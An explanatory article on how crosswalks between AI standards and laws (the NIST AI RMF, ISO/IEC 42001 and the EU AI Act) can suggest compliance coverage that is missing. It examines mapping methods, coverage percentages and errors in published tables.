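# How crosswalks between AI standards and technical methods can create illusory coverage

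## What is a compliance crosswalk, and why do organisations use one?

A compliance crosswalk is a table that pairs the clauses of one standard, framework or law with the clauses of another, or with the methods an organisation uses to meet them. A clause here means any numbered requirement, recommendation or outcome. Organisations that build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) use crosswalks to keep track of rules and guidance that overlap but are worded differently. One published example pairs the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI. Microsoft supplied the table, and NIST lists it on its *Crosswalk Documents* page with crosswalks to other standards and national guidelines.

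In the copy that NIST hosts, one row pairs an outcome labelled Measure 2.6 with four entries from ISO/IEC 42001: recording of event logs, operation and monitoring, verification and validation, and AI risk assessment. To achieve Measure 2.6, an organisation regularly evaluates its AI system for safety risks, demonstrates that the system is safe, keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance and ensures the system can fail safely.

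A company can meet all four ISO/IEC 42001 entries without showing that its AI system is safe, though a reader could easily conclude otherwise. For logs, the company decides at which stages of the system's life to keep them, with the period of use as the minimum. For operation and monitoring, it defines and documents what the running system needs. For verification and validation, it documents its measures and the criteria for using them. For risk assessment, it carries out assessments at planned intervals and keeps the results. A company could do all of this for a system that its own tests had shown to be dangerous. Other parts of the standard would then require the company to treat the risks it finds and its management to approve any that remain, but the row does not list those parts, and management approval of a risk does not demonstrate safety.

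The row is still useful to someone who wants to know where ISO/IEC 42001 deals with safety, because logs, monitoring, testing and risk assessment all bear on it. But the table has only two columns, so the reader has to guess whether a match means that two clauses ask for the same thing or only that they cover the same topic.

### Three instruments of different kinds

NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and not specific to any sector. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture; map covers a system's context and the harm it might do; measure covers testing and tracking risks; manage covers responding to them. The functions contain 72 subcategories, including Measure 2.6, each of which briefly describes an outcome. Users may choose among them, and NIST warns that its "actions do not constitute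 a checklist". NIST is now revising the text. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, so anyone who relies on a crosswalk to version 1.0 will have to check it against the replacement.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard. It governs how an organisation sets policy, assigns roles, assesses risk and improves, but does not set how well any product must perform. Its main requirements, in Clauses 4 to 10, cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement (Bureau of Indian Standards, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System*, 2024, an identical national edition). Accredited bodies certify organisations against the standard, typically for three years with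 annual surveillance audits, according to Dhiman's comparison of the three instruments, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

Annex A of the standard adds 38 controls. A control is a measure that an organisation adopts to meet a clause or reduce a risk, such as a review step or an access rule. An organisation does not have to adopt all 38. It selects the ones it needs to treat its risks, adds its own where Annex A is not sufficient, and lists the necessary controls in a Statement of Applicability, which also gives reasons for including or excluding controls. Two certified companies can therefore have quite different controls.

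In the crosswalk's row for Measure 2.6, three of the four entries refer to controls that a company may leave out if it can justify the omission. Only the fourth, the clause on risk assessment, binds every certified organisation. A buyer needs to see a company's Statement of Applicability to find out whether the company has adopted a control, but the standard requires companies to make their chosen controls available to outsiders only "as appropriate". The company also sets the scope of the management system that the certifier examines. Microsoft, for instance, announced certification for two product lines, Azure AI Foundry Models and Microsoft Security Copilot.

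The EU AI Act is binding law. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness and certain systems used in education and employment. The requirements cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, information for the organisations that deploy the system, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They apply to each individual system, and a company's duties depend on its role, such as provider or deployer. An organisation's management system, even if well run, does not meet these requirements by itself. Stand-alone high-risk systems have until December 2027 to comply. The conditions under which following a standard can count as compliance are a separate legal question.

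A row that joins any two of these texts may therefore pair a sentence about a company's procedures with a sentence about one particular system. Dhiman counts this among the differences that "cannot be mapped away". The others are legal status and the concept of risk. The Act classifies systems largely by whether their intended purpose appears on a list, while users of the NIST framework assess risk in context and keep reassessing it.

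### From clause to effect

It takes several steps for a sentence in a standard to result in fewer people being harmed. The table below lists these steps for an imaginary lender that uses AI to score credit applicants.

| Link | What it consists of | The lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | A numbered requirement, recommendation or outcome | Measure 2.11: evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results |
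| Control | A measure the organisation adopts | An assessment, before each release, of how the model affects different groups |
| Technical method | A procedure applied to the system or its data | A comparison of how often the model refuses creditworthy applicants in each group |
| Evidence of application | Records showing that staff ran the method on the system in use | Dated results for the current version, with the test data and the threshold for failure |
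| Evidence of effect | Data showing that the control lowers the frequency or severity of the harm | Figures showing that wrongful refusals fell because of the control |

A crosswalk documents only the upper part of this chain. The Microsoft table matches Measure 2.11 with two entries on impact assessment, one for individuals and groups and one for societies. An assessor who followed them would have to consider who might suffer from the system, but the row includes no bias test or threshold. The row for Measure 2.6 comes a little closer to a technical method because it includes event logs, but the control leaves the organisation to decide what to record and what to do with the records.

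Some crosswalks extend to technical methods. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) pairs automated checks in a software pipeline with obligations in the AI Act and with the NIST functions. The checks cover bias and data quality at the data stage, then accuracy and robustness during training. Each check passes or fails and leaves a record that an auditor can inspect. The paper presents the mapping as illustrative and aligns it with the purpose of each control, without attempting article-by-article compliance. The evidence comes from running the pipeline, so a company that copied the table but never ran the checks would have no records to show an auditor.

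Coverage is illusory when a crosswalk appears to show it but checking the obligations, the implementation or the effects reveals that it is missing. The chain breaks somewhere beyond the part that the table documents. In the lender's case, the break could come early, if the impact assessment never led to a bias test, or later, if staff tested a version of the model that was never used on applicants. It could also come at the end, if the lender tests every release and files every result but still refuses as many creditworthy people as before. The crosswalk row looks the same in all these cases. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith and the crosswalk accurately compares the two texts.

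ISO/IEC 42001 goes further than the crosswalk because it also addresses whether controls work. A note to its definition of a control states that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect." Clause 8.1 requires organisations to monitor the effectiveness of their controls, and Clause 8.3 requires them to verify that their plan for treating risks is effective. The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. A lender could therefore report success without counting wrongful loan refusals if its planned result was a bias test on every release, but not if its planned result was fewer wrongful refusals.

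The same question remains open for the NIST framework as a whole. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) left ways of measuring "bottom-line improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems" to the institute's future activities. NIST's roadmap for the framework lists ten priorities. The first entry is alignment with international standards, including producing crosswalks, and the fifth is measuring effectiveness.

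### The case for crosswalks

Organisations use crosswalks to avoid duplicating compliance work. Dhiman describes firms in which the security team pursues ISO/IEC 42001, the engineers follow the NIST framework and the lawyers read the AI Act, each in isolation. These firms end up with separate AI system inventories, risk registers and monitoring reports, and pay for the duplicated work. His evidence is largely documents and practitioners' accounts, and he has not yet tested his own unified scheme in the field, but logging shows how the requirements can overlap. The ISO control requires event logs at least while a system is in use, Measure 2.4 in the NIST framework calls for monitoring a system's behaviour in production, and the AI Act requires record-keeping for high-risk systems. With a crosswalk, an engineer can quickly find all three requirements and design one logging system to serve them.

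Crosswalks appeal more to organisations that answer to several supervisors. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), written for US banks, insurers and investment firms by a consultancy with services to sell, presents the NIST framework as a "common spine" that lets a firm use one programme to answer the Federal Reserve, the insurance commissioners, the securities regulator and New York's financial regulator. The guide concedes that no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule, so a bank that organises its work this way still has to meet each supervisor's expectations in that supervisor's terms.

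A second benefit is a shared vocabulary. Japan's AI Safety Institute and NIST began their joint work with a crosswalk on terminology in April 2024 and moved on to concepts that September. This order is sound because a word like "risk" may have different meanings in different clauses. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, whether good or bad.

Crosswalks are often meant only to guide a reader. The crosswalk between NIST's framework and two other ISO/IEC standards, on the life cycle and the applications of AI systems, highlights what the texts have in common and where the framework can inform people who use the standards. A loose match does little harm here, because a reader who follows it to a clause of little use loses only a few minutes.

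Crosswalks also speed up the search for gaps. An organisation that has already worked through the NIST framework can go down the ISO column and mark every entry for which it has nothing to show. Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 includes a similar check, in which an organisation compares its chosen controls with Annex A to verify that it has omitted none that it needs. Gaps found this way are solid information, because a control that does not exist cannot be working. A filled row is much weaker evidence of coverage, since the control it points to may not exist or may not work.

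Matching is easiest where standards bodies have planned for it. ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause numbers, titles and much of its core text with other ISO management system standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. A company certified to ISO/IEC 27001 already runs internal audits under a clause with the same number and nearly the same wording, and can extend those audits to AI. The NIST framework and the AI Act don't share this structure, so the mapper has to use judgement when matching them to ISO/IEC 42001.

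### Who relies on them

Compliance teams are the most obvious users of crosswalks. INCITS (2023), the US committee for information technology standards, held a workshop with NIST on applying the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk, with worked examples from the govern, map and measure functions. The organisers left auditing to a future workshop. The workshop took place in September 2023, three months before the standard came out, and the crosswalk that NIST hosts still refers to the standard's final draft.

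Software vendors have built on the same material. myctrl.tools' *Alignment with other organizational policies*, a page in a compliance tool, reuses the Microsoft table to connect an ISO entry with NIST's outcomes on security and privacy. Under that ISO entry, an organisation identifies which of its other policies affect its aims for AI or apply to them. This may well lead it to its security policy, but it doesn't establish whether the system is secure. In *How Can ISO/IEC 42001 & NIST AI RMF Help Comply*, Chaudhary (2025), who runs a company that sells compliance software, presents the two voluntary texts as helping organisations comply with the AI Act.

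Data443's *Mapping AI Controls to NIST AI RMF and ISO 42001* maps clauses directly to product features, including a policy engine, a risk score and a tamper-evident audit log. The vendor offers the full table as a spreadsheet that a compliance team can drop into "evidence packages and prospect deliverables". A table that began as a guide for readers is then presented as evidence to prospective buyers, who may be unable to see the system behind it. NIST cautions on its own list of crosswalks that including one does not imply that either document comprehensively covers the other, but nothing requires a vendor to repeat that caution in its spreadsheet.

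Certifiers have less excuse for relying on a crosswalk, because they audit against the text of the standard itself, but they can use one as an index to a client's evidence. Public authorities both produce crosswalks and give companies reasons to use them. Singapore's media and technology regulator has contributed crosswalks to NIST's list, and according to Dhiman, US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the NIST framework as an expected baseline. Colorado's original AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, went further by recognising both the framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, a ground on which a company can escape liability even if the allegations against it are true. Under such a rule, a company that has followed some other standard has good reason to offer a crosswalk in its defence, and a court would have to decide how much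 a filled row proves.

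## What does a filled row in a crosswalk claim?

A filled row in a two-column crosswalk claims only that its two entries are related. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, complain that many existing mappings go no further. In their example, a mapper pairs a standard's identity governance control with the account management control in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. A reader of that row cannot tell whether the two controls are equivalent or merely overlap, or whether one helps to achieve the other, is part of it, or is a precondition for it. Such a mapping saves people a little time, but they still have to read both texts to work out the relation.

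NIST issued the report as guidance for mapping its cybersecurity and privacy publications, though the method should work for any subject. Before pairing anything, the mapper writes down who will use the table and why, what kinds of elements it will pair, which direction the mapping runs and how exhaustive it will be. The mapper then chooses a style, which determines what each row can record.

### How a mapper can state the relation

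The simplest style is the concept crosswalk, which records only that two elements are related. Microsoft's two-column table fits this definition. Scarfone and colleagues recommend the style for pointing readers to further information, for pairing elements of very different kinds and for mappers with few resources. Some mappers also use it as a first draft. NIST's *National OLIR Program* (2024), the instructions for submitting mappings to NIST's online catalogue, includes a template for each style. The crosswalk template has no field for the type of relation or the reason for it, so a mapper can follow every instruction without telling the reader how or why two elements are related.

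Supportive mapping is more informative. A supports B when an organisation can use A, alone or together with other things, to achieve B "in whole or in part". Because of those last words, a company that has done A may have achieved all of B or a small fraction of it. The mapper can narrow the claim by adding one of three properties:

- **Example of:** A is one way to achieve B, but an organisation could achieve B without it.
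- **Integral to:** A is a component of B, and nobody can achieve B without it.
- **Precedes:** A is not part of B, but an organisation must achieve A before it can apply B.

Scarfone and colleagues illustrate the first two properties with a certificate authority, a service that signs digital certificates so that others can trust them. Signed certificates are an example of how an organisation can verify and revoke its devices' credentials, and they are integral to binding a device's identity to its credential. If A is integral to B, then A is necessary for B but may not be sufficient, even though "integral to" may sound like the strongest of the three properties. For example, a lender needs test data to test its credit model for bias, but it can collect the data without ever running the test.

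The supportive style also has labels for elements that are identical (the same words), equivalent (the same meaning in different words) or contrary (at least one part of one contradicts part of the other). Contrary pairs are easy to miss in a plain crosswalk. If one clause required a company to delete user records after a month and another required it to keep them for six months, a mapper could put both in a row about record-keeping, and the row would look like any other match.

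Set theory mapping classifies the relationship between two elements, A and B. A can be a subset of B, a superset of B or equal to B. The two can also intersect, so that they share some content and each has some of its own, or they can have no relationship. The mapper must also say whether the comparison is based on the elements' wording (a syntactic rationale), their meaning (a semantic rationale) or the results of carrying them out (a functional rationale).

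The choice of rationale can change which relationship a row claims. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its Privacy Framework each include an outcome on issuing, managing, verifying, revoking and auditing identities and credentials. Both cover authorised devices and processes, but the cybersecurity version adds "users" where the privacy version adds "individuals". The two outcomes intersect if compared by wording, since each contains a word that the other lacks. If they are compared by meaning, the relationship depends on what those words mean in their respective documents. The outcomes are equal if the words mean the same thing. If users are only some of the individuals, the cybersecurity outcome is a subset of the privacy one, and a company that checks only its users' credentials falls short of the privacy outcome. NIST's mapping lists the pair as equal with a semantic rationale, so a reader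 who knows the rationale can check the claim by comparing the meanings of the two words.

Scarfone and colleagues also describe structural mapping, which records that one element (the child) sits under another (the parent) in a document's hierarchy. A row of this kind doesn't show whether an organisation needs the child to achieve the parent.

Anyone can turn a detailed mapping into a plain crosswalk by deleting the columns that describe the relation, but adding them to a plain crosswalk takes an expert. Software can convert "equal" into "equivalent" and "subset of" into "supports (integral to)", but it cannot convert "intersects with" into any supportive relation, because "intersects with" doesn't specify how the two elements overlap.

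### When meeting one clause also meets another

Compliance teams usually want to know whether meeting clause A guarantees that a company has met clause B. To answer, they have to break both clauses into single obligations, the smallest parts that a company can meet or miss independently. If A and B are the sets of these obligations, meeting A guarantees meeting B only if A contains every obligation in B (B ⊆ A). The table applies this test to the main relations.

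| Relation of A to B | What the mapper claims | Does meeting A meet B? |
|---|---|---|
| Related (plain crosswalk) | A and B have some connection | Unknown |
| Supports, or supports as an example of | A helps to achieve B, in whole or in part | Unknown |
| Supports, integral to | Nobody can achieve B without A | Not by itself |
| Supports, precedes | A has to come before B | No |
| Is supported by, integral to | Nobody can achieve A without B | Yes |
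| Equivalent or equal in meaning | A and B require the same things | Yes |
| Superset of | A contains all of B and more | Yes |
| Subset of | B contains all of A and more | No |
| Intersects with | A and B share some content, and each has more | No |
| Contrary | Part of A contradicts part of B | No, and meeting A may prevent it |

Several clauses may also cover B together. Dhiman finds that the links between ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act are many-to-many, so the test often has to apply to a group of clauses. If a row lists clauses A₁, A₂ and A₃ against B, the three together must contain every obligation in B. Four clauses that each contain the same fifth of B cover only a fifth of it, even though a row with four entries may look better supported than a row with one.

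The direction of the relation also matters, because swapping "subset" and "superset" reverses the conclusion. NIST's documents are inconsistent about this. In the worked example by Scarfone and colleagues, the relation runs from the NIST publication to the other document, but NIST's instructions define the same field in the opposite direction. A reader who finds "superset of" in a spreadsheet should check a few rows to see which way the mapper meant it.

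A harder problem is that a clause can cover a broader topic than another and yet require less. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024), an overview of NIST's catalogue, compares an outcome on managing the identities and credentials of users, services and hardware with a control on authentication to cryptographic modules. The control specifies in detail one part of the outcome's broader topic. But a company could manage its credentials without the particular authentication mechanisms that the control requires, so meeting the outcome does not guarantee meeting the control.

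This confusion seems to affect at least one published AI mapping. The Secure Controls Framework is a catalogue of generic controls to which its publisher maps laws and standards. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* (2026) lists Article 9(1) of the Act as a "subset of" a generic control called Risk Management Program. Article 9(1) requires a risk management system for high-risk AI, which the provider must document and maintain. The generic control requires only that a company have mechanisms to help it put risk management controls in place, and it does not mention AI or documentation. A bank whose risk programme handled credit risk well but ignored its AI systems could meet the generic control and still breach Article 9(1). The row makes sense if it means that AI risk management is a kind of risk management, but it would mislead a bank that took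 it to mean that meeting the generic control was enough to comply with Article 9(1).

Naming a relation doesn't guarantee a sensible match either. The same mapping pairs Article 10(2)(a), which requires data governance to deal with "the relevant design choices", with a control on minimising the use of sensitive data in testing, training and research. It lists the relation as "intersects with", the rationale as functional and the strength as five. A team could remove every sensitive record from its training data without making or recording any other design choice about the data.

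NIST's instructions let mappers add a strength score from zero to ten, using expert judgement rather than a prescribed method. Mappers are also told to choose the rationale and relation that give the highest score, which may favour the most generous reading they can defend. NIST reserves a ten for equal elements and caps subsets at nine. The Secure Controls Framework gives its Article 9(1) row a ten, which on NIST's scale would mean that the two texts are equal.

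### Why overlap does not carry along a chain

Suppose three clauses contain the following obligations:

- A = {1, 2}
- B = {2, 3}
- C = {3, 4}

Suppose A requires a company to publish an AI policy and assess risks every year, B requires the annual risk assessment and a test of the model for bias, and C requires the bias test and a way for a person to override the model's decisions. A overlaps with B, and B overlaps with C, but A and C have no requirements in common. If a company that meets A follows the chain through B and claims credit for C, it is claiming a bias test and a human override that it may never have had.

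Unlike overlap, containment is transitive, so if A contains B and B contains C, then A contains C. Equality is transitive too. We can therefore safely infer a relation across a chain of mappings only if every link is containment in the same direction or equality. A plain crosswalk doesn't show which links are merely overlaps, so readers can't tell whether the inference is safe.

W3C (2009), the web standards body, specified a data model called SKOS for linking terms in thesauri and similar vocabularies. SKOS has several kinds of match, but only exact matches can be chained. If A is a close match for B and B is a close match for C, software cannot infer that A is a close match for C. Broader and narrower matches can't be chained either, although set logic would allow it.

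Chains arise on a large scale when a mapper routes every framework through a central one. This saves labour, because comparing 20 frameworks directly with one another takes 190 tables, while comparing each of them with a common hub takes 20. Readers can then relate any two of the frameworks by finding clauses that map to the same hub entry, even though nobody has compared those clauses with each other.

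The Secure Controls Framework is such a hub. It maps Article 9(1) of the AI Act as a subset of its Risk Management Program control. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2024* (2026) also maps Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, on AI risk assessment, as a subset of that control. Even if both rows are correct, they do not show that the clause and the article share any obligation, because two subsets of the same set can have nothing in common. For compliance with the clause to count toward compliance with the article, the clause would have to contain the control, but in the mapping the control contains the clause.

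A hub can work for a company that implements the hub's own controls. If a control contains all the obligations in two laws, a company that implements it in full meets both. The error comes from using the hub to map one outer framework to another.

Every mapping in NIST's catalogue also has a NIST publication on one side. A tool on the site lists pairs of elements from two other documents that link to the same NIST element. For example, one requirement in SP 800-171, NIST's rules for contractors that hold sensitive government information, leads to a control in SP 800-53 and from there to four different outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework. Keller and colleagues recommend using these derived links to decide which passages to compare, but warn that the links are neither verified nor authoritative. They write that an organisation that implements one element is not necessarily implementing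 the other, even when the relationship is "equal". This is more cautious than set logic requires, but it is sensible if one mapper has judged equality by wording and another by outcome.

Some evidence suggests that chained links can stay accurate under favourable conditions. *Lost in Translation* (Tordai, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2010) studied two-step chains between large vocabularies in biomedicine, cultural heritage and library cataloguing. Human experts judged samples of the links and counted only exact and close matches as correct. In biomedicine, 94% of the original links were correct, and so were 92% of the links derived by chaining them. If errors had simply compounded, the second figure would have been about 88%. But the original links joined terms that were supposed to mean the same or nearly the same thing, and even then some chains changed the meaning, such as one that led from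 "blurred vision" to the broader "vision abnormal". An AI crosswalk whose rows are mostly overlaps starts from much weaker links, and wrongly assuming that a company has met a legal duty does more harm than confusing two search terms.

### Counting coverage

Many crosswalks come with a coverage percentage. The simplest is row coverage, the share of clauses that have at least one match. NIST's catalogue has a field that works this way, which mappers mark "Comprehensive: Yes" if every element in the outside document has a match in the NIST publication, however weak. Obligation coverage is the share of individual obligations that the matched material meets in full.

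The difference can be large. In an invented example, a company maps its existing controls to a framework with ten clauses, each containing five obligations, and finds a match for every clause. An auditor then checks the 50 obligations one by one.

| What the auditor counts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses with at least one match | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Single obligations that the matched controls meet in full | 22 of 50 | 44% |
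| Of all 50, obligations with evidence from the system in use | 12 of 50 | 24% |
| Of all 50, obligations with evidence of effect | 5 of 50 | 10% |

The company could truthfully report any of these figures as its coverage. The auditor can find the drop from 100% to 44% by reading only the framework and the descriptions of the company's controls. The further drop to 24% comes from missing records, such as when a policy requires a test but nobody can produce the results. In the last line, the auditor counts only obligations for which the company has data showing that the control reduced the relevant harm.

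Suppose the 22 obligations are spread unevenly, so that the company meets all five in each of two clauses, three in another, two in each of two more and one in each of the remaining five. Only two of the ten clauses are complete, so a regulator who required full compliance with each clause would score the company at 20%. Row coverage would be the same for a company that met all 50 obligations. Because a match may rest on a shared topic, a table with every row filled could in principle correspond to no obligations met.

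Obligation coverage also has weaknesses. The score depends on how someone divides the clauses into obligations. If the company split each of its two complete clauses into ten obligations instead of five, its score would rise from 22 of 50 (44%) to 32 of 60 (53%) without any change to its controls. An auditor can prevent this by fixing the list of obligations before the matching starts. The percentage also gives a minor filing duty the same weight as a duty to test for dangerous failures. And some obligations, such as registering a system, may have no measurable effect on harm, so the company can be doing well even if the last line of the table is below 100%.

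### One vendor's percentages

Published figures can differ just as widely for a single pair of texts. TheArtOfService sells compliance tools, and its mappings are used here as examples, not as authorities on either text. Its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 vs EU AI Act* lists 112 mapped controls, no gaps and 100% coverage at the top. Further down, it describes a more detailed crosswalk, which the company sells for $299, as having 39.5% coverage and 26 gaps.

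The 100% is the share of ISO controls that have at least one candidate match somewhere in the AI Act, before any review, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the ISO standard covers the whole Act. It is a form of row coverage, but it counts rows of the ISO standard, so a company can't use it to work out how much of the Act it has dealt with. If all 38 ISO controls had matched the same article, the figure would still have been 100%. The 39.5% is the share of the Act's requirements, 17 of 43, that TheArtOfService judges a company's existing ISO work to "evidence".

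TheArtOfService has other figures for the same two texts. Its AI Act page gives 98% for ISO/IEC 42001 under the words "you already cover". A separate entry for the ISO standard, which the vendor divides into 50 controls instead of 38, shows 28% for the Act.

| Figure | Direction | What TheArtOfService counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ISO to AI Act | All 38 ISO controls have a candidate match |
| 39.5% | ISO to AI Act | ISO work evidences 17 of the Act's 43 requirements, after review |
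| 28% | ISO to AI Act | 14 of 50 ISO controls have a match |
| 98% | AI Act to ISO | 42 of the Act's 43 requirements have a match |
| 57.9% | AI Act to ISO | Work on the Act evidences 22 of 38 ISO controls, after review |

The reviewed figures are better, but they still count whole requirements. TheArtOfService treats Article 10 of the Act, on data and data governance, as evidenced based on one ISO control, which requires a company to define and document its data quality requirements and verify that its data meet them. Article 10(2) alone lists eight matters that data governance must address, including where the data came from, what they are supposed to measure and whether they contain biases that could lead to discrimination. A company could meet the ISO control by defining quality as having no missing or outdated entries and verifying that, without ever looking for bias. Counting the obligations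 in Article 10 separately would probably give a lower score.

The 38 controls in the vendor's count are the optional ones in Annex A, so a certified company may not have all the controls that the 17 requirements depend on. A company that excluded the data quality control, for example, would have no basis for claiming to cover Article 10. The count may also understate coverage, because it omits the standard's main clauses, including the mandatory one on risk assessment, which is relevant to the Act's risk management requirements.

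TheArtOfService discloses that an AI tool, Claude Code, judged the mappings and that no practitioner read them line by line. A further review of the ISO mapping, meant to argue against each match, examined 88 candidates and removed none. TheArtOfService's *AI governance* reports that review rejected 9 of 41 candidates for the mapping from the NIST framework to the Act, so such a review can find errors. The ISO matches may have been good, or the reviewer may have been lenient, and the Article 10 example gives some reason to suspect leniency.

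The vendor explains on the same page why its two headline figures differ, and elsewhere tells customers that a crosswalk "is not an assessment". The page is still hard to use. Its summary text reports 45 ISO controls with no equivalent in the Act, although the page counts only 38 ISO controls in total and shows a match for each. Someone who read only the top of the page would see no gaps, but the reviewed crosswalk lists Article 14 as one of the 26. That article requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use.

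## What do the published AI crosswalks connect, and would another mapper agree?

In the copy that NIST hosts, Microsoft's crosswalk between the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 lists at least one ISO entry for each of the framework's 72 subcategories (19 under govern, 18 under map, 22 under measure and 13 under manage). Four subcategories have only one entry. Others have many, partly because the mapper used some ISO entries repeatedly. The entry on assessing an AI system's impact on individuals and groups appears for 16 subcategories, covering outcomes as different as diverse teams, feedback from outsiders and the evaluation of bias.

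This repetition obscures differences between the outcomes. Govern 6.1 calls for policies on the risks of third-party data and software, including infringement of intellectual property. Govern 6.2 calls for contingency processes in case a high-risk third-party system fails, and Manage 3.1 calls for regular monitoring of third-party resources. All three map to the same two ISO entries, one on suppliers and one on allocating responsibilities. A company with well-drafted supplier contracts could meet both entries and still have no plan for an outage.

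Most of the ISO entries start with B because they point to Annex B of the standard. As Dhiman explains, Annex B gives guidance on implementing the controls in Annex A. The two annexes use matching numbers, so B.6.2.4 is the guidance for control A.6.2.4. A reader who follows one of these entries finds the guidance and has to turn to Annex A for the control itself.

### Five rows read against both texts

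The table below includes the safety and bias rows discussed earlier and three more, on security, deactivation and retirement. The last column gives something a company could lack even if it met every ISO entry in the row.

| NIST outcome | What the company has to achieve | ISO entries in the row | What it could still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.6 | Demonstrate that the system is safe, stays within the risk tolerance and can fail safely | Event logs; operation and monitoring; verification and validation; risk assessment | A result showing that the system is safe |
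| Measure 2.7 | Evaluate security and resilience, and document the evaluation | Data for development; roles and responsibilities; alignment with other policies; impact assessment process; objectives for development; design documentation; objectives for use | A security test |
| Measure 2.11 | Evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results | Impact on individuals and groups; impact on societies | A comparison of results between groups |
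| Manage 2.4 | Have working mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for replacing, disengaging or deactivating a system that departs from its intended use | Intended use; information for users; technical documentation; design and development processes | A way to switch the system off, and someone authorised to do it |
| Govern 1.7 | Have processes for retiring systems safely | Operation and monitoring | A plan for retirement |

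The entries for Measure 2.6 at least concern the system and its behaviour. Measure 2.7 has nearly twice as many entries, but they are much weaker. The design documentation may describe threats that the developers considered, and another company policy may require penetration tests, but the reader would have to check both elsewhere. A company could assign its AI roles, write its objectives and document its design without anyone testing the system by attacking it.

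The ISO control on verification and validation would be an obvious addition to that row. NIST names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and Measures 2.5 to 2.11 deal with them one by one. Microsoft's table lists the control for only two of them, validity and safety, although a company could also use it to organise tests of security, transparency, explainability, privacy or fairness. In those five rows the table may understate what ISO/IEC 42001 offers, so a company that relied on the table to find gaps could be misled too.

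The row for Manage 2.4 has a similar omission. Someone has to know that it is their job to turn the system off, but the row leaves out the ISO control on AI roles and responsibilities, which appears in the row on security evaluation. The Manage 2.4 entries are mostly about documents. A hospital could have complete documentation for a triage system and still have nobody on the night shift with the authority to take it out of service.

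For Govern 1.7, the mapper probably reasoned that a company can learn from monitoring when a system has reached the end of its useful life. But the ISO control concerns what a running system needs, such as monitoring, repairs and updates. Retiring a system raises other problems, including what to do with its stored data and how to protect other systems that depend on its output.

None of these rows is false as a crosswalk, but they don't show that a company has done the work. Even ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Gap Analysis* (2025), a certification body's checklist of questions about the controls, drawn from the ISO standard itself, warns that answering yes to every item "does not guarantee certification".

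### Who made the table, and how carefully

Dhiman writes that NIST "itself has published" crosswalks to international standards. This is true of some crosswalks. NIST lists itself as the provider of an early crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to managing AI risk, but lists Microsoft as the provider of the one to ISO/IEC 42001. People who find the Microsoft crosswalk on a US government website, under a title that begins with NIST's name, can easily mistake one company's reading of the two texts for NIST's own.

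NIST staff review submissions against a short list of conditions. The table must accurately reflect the contents of NIST's framework, must not advertise a product, and must map to a resource freely available online. The conditions don't require an accurate account of the other document. ISO/IEC 42001 also doesn't seem to meet the last condition, because ISO sells it, and a reader who wants to check the ISO half of a row usually has to buy the standard first.

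Several slips suggest that nobody proofread the ISO column closely:

- Govern 3.2 lists "B.3.2 Management review inputs". Elsewhere in the table, B.3.2 is the entry on AI roles and responsibilities, and management review inputs are clause 9.3.2.
- Map 1.4 lists "B.2.2 Customers". Elsewhere B.2.2 is the AI policy, and customers are B.10.4.
- Map 1.5 lists "6.1.1 Objective", where other rows have "6.1.1 General".
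- Govern 5.2 appears twice, with different ISO entries each time, and Manage 1.1 lists verification and validation twice.

A person can often guess what the mapper meant. Govern 3.2 is about roles in overseeing AI, so the number is probably right and the title wrong. For Map 1.4, which is about the business value of a system, either the policy entry or the customers entry would make some sense. Compliance software that imports the table has to use either the number or the title, so two products could produce different crosswalks from the same file.

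### How a crosswalk goes out of date

Microsoft used the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, but this has caused few problems because the published standard kept the draft's numbering, so the entries still point to the right places. The NIST entries are more likely to become outdated because NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is under revision. Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2 are likely to change because both mention demographic diversity, one of the subjects the White House wants removed.

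Renumbering would do more harm than rewording. If NIST deleted Govern 3.1 and gave its number to Govern 3.2, a tool that stored only the numbers would match the outcome on human oversight roles with ISO entries that the mapper had chosen for team diversity. Every row would still be filled, and nobody would get an error message.

Replacing a crosswalk can take years. NIST's list includes a January 2023 crosswalk to a final draft of ISO/IEC 23894, and the standards committee INCITS didn't replace that crosswalk until August 2025. In October 2023, NIST published a crosswalk to AI Verify, Singapore's AI testing framework. NIST issued a profile for generative AI in July 2024, and Singapore's regulator supplied a table for that profile in May 2025. Between those two dates, a company that used only the 2023 crosswalk had no mapping for the risks that the profile added.

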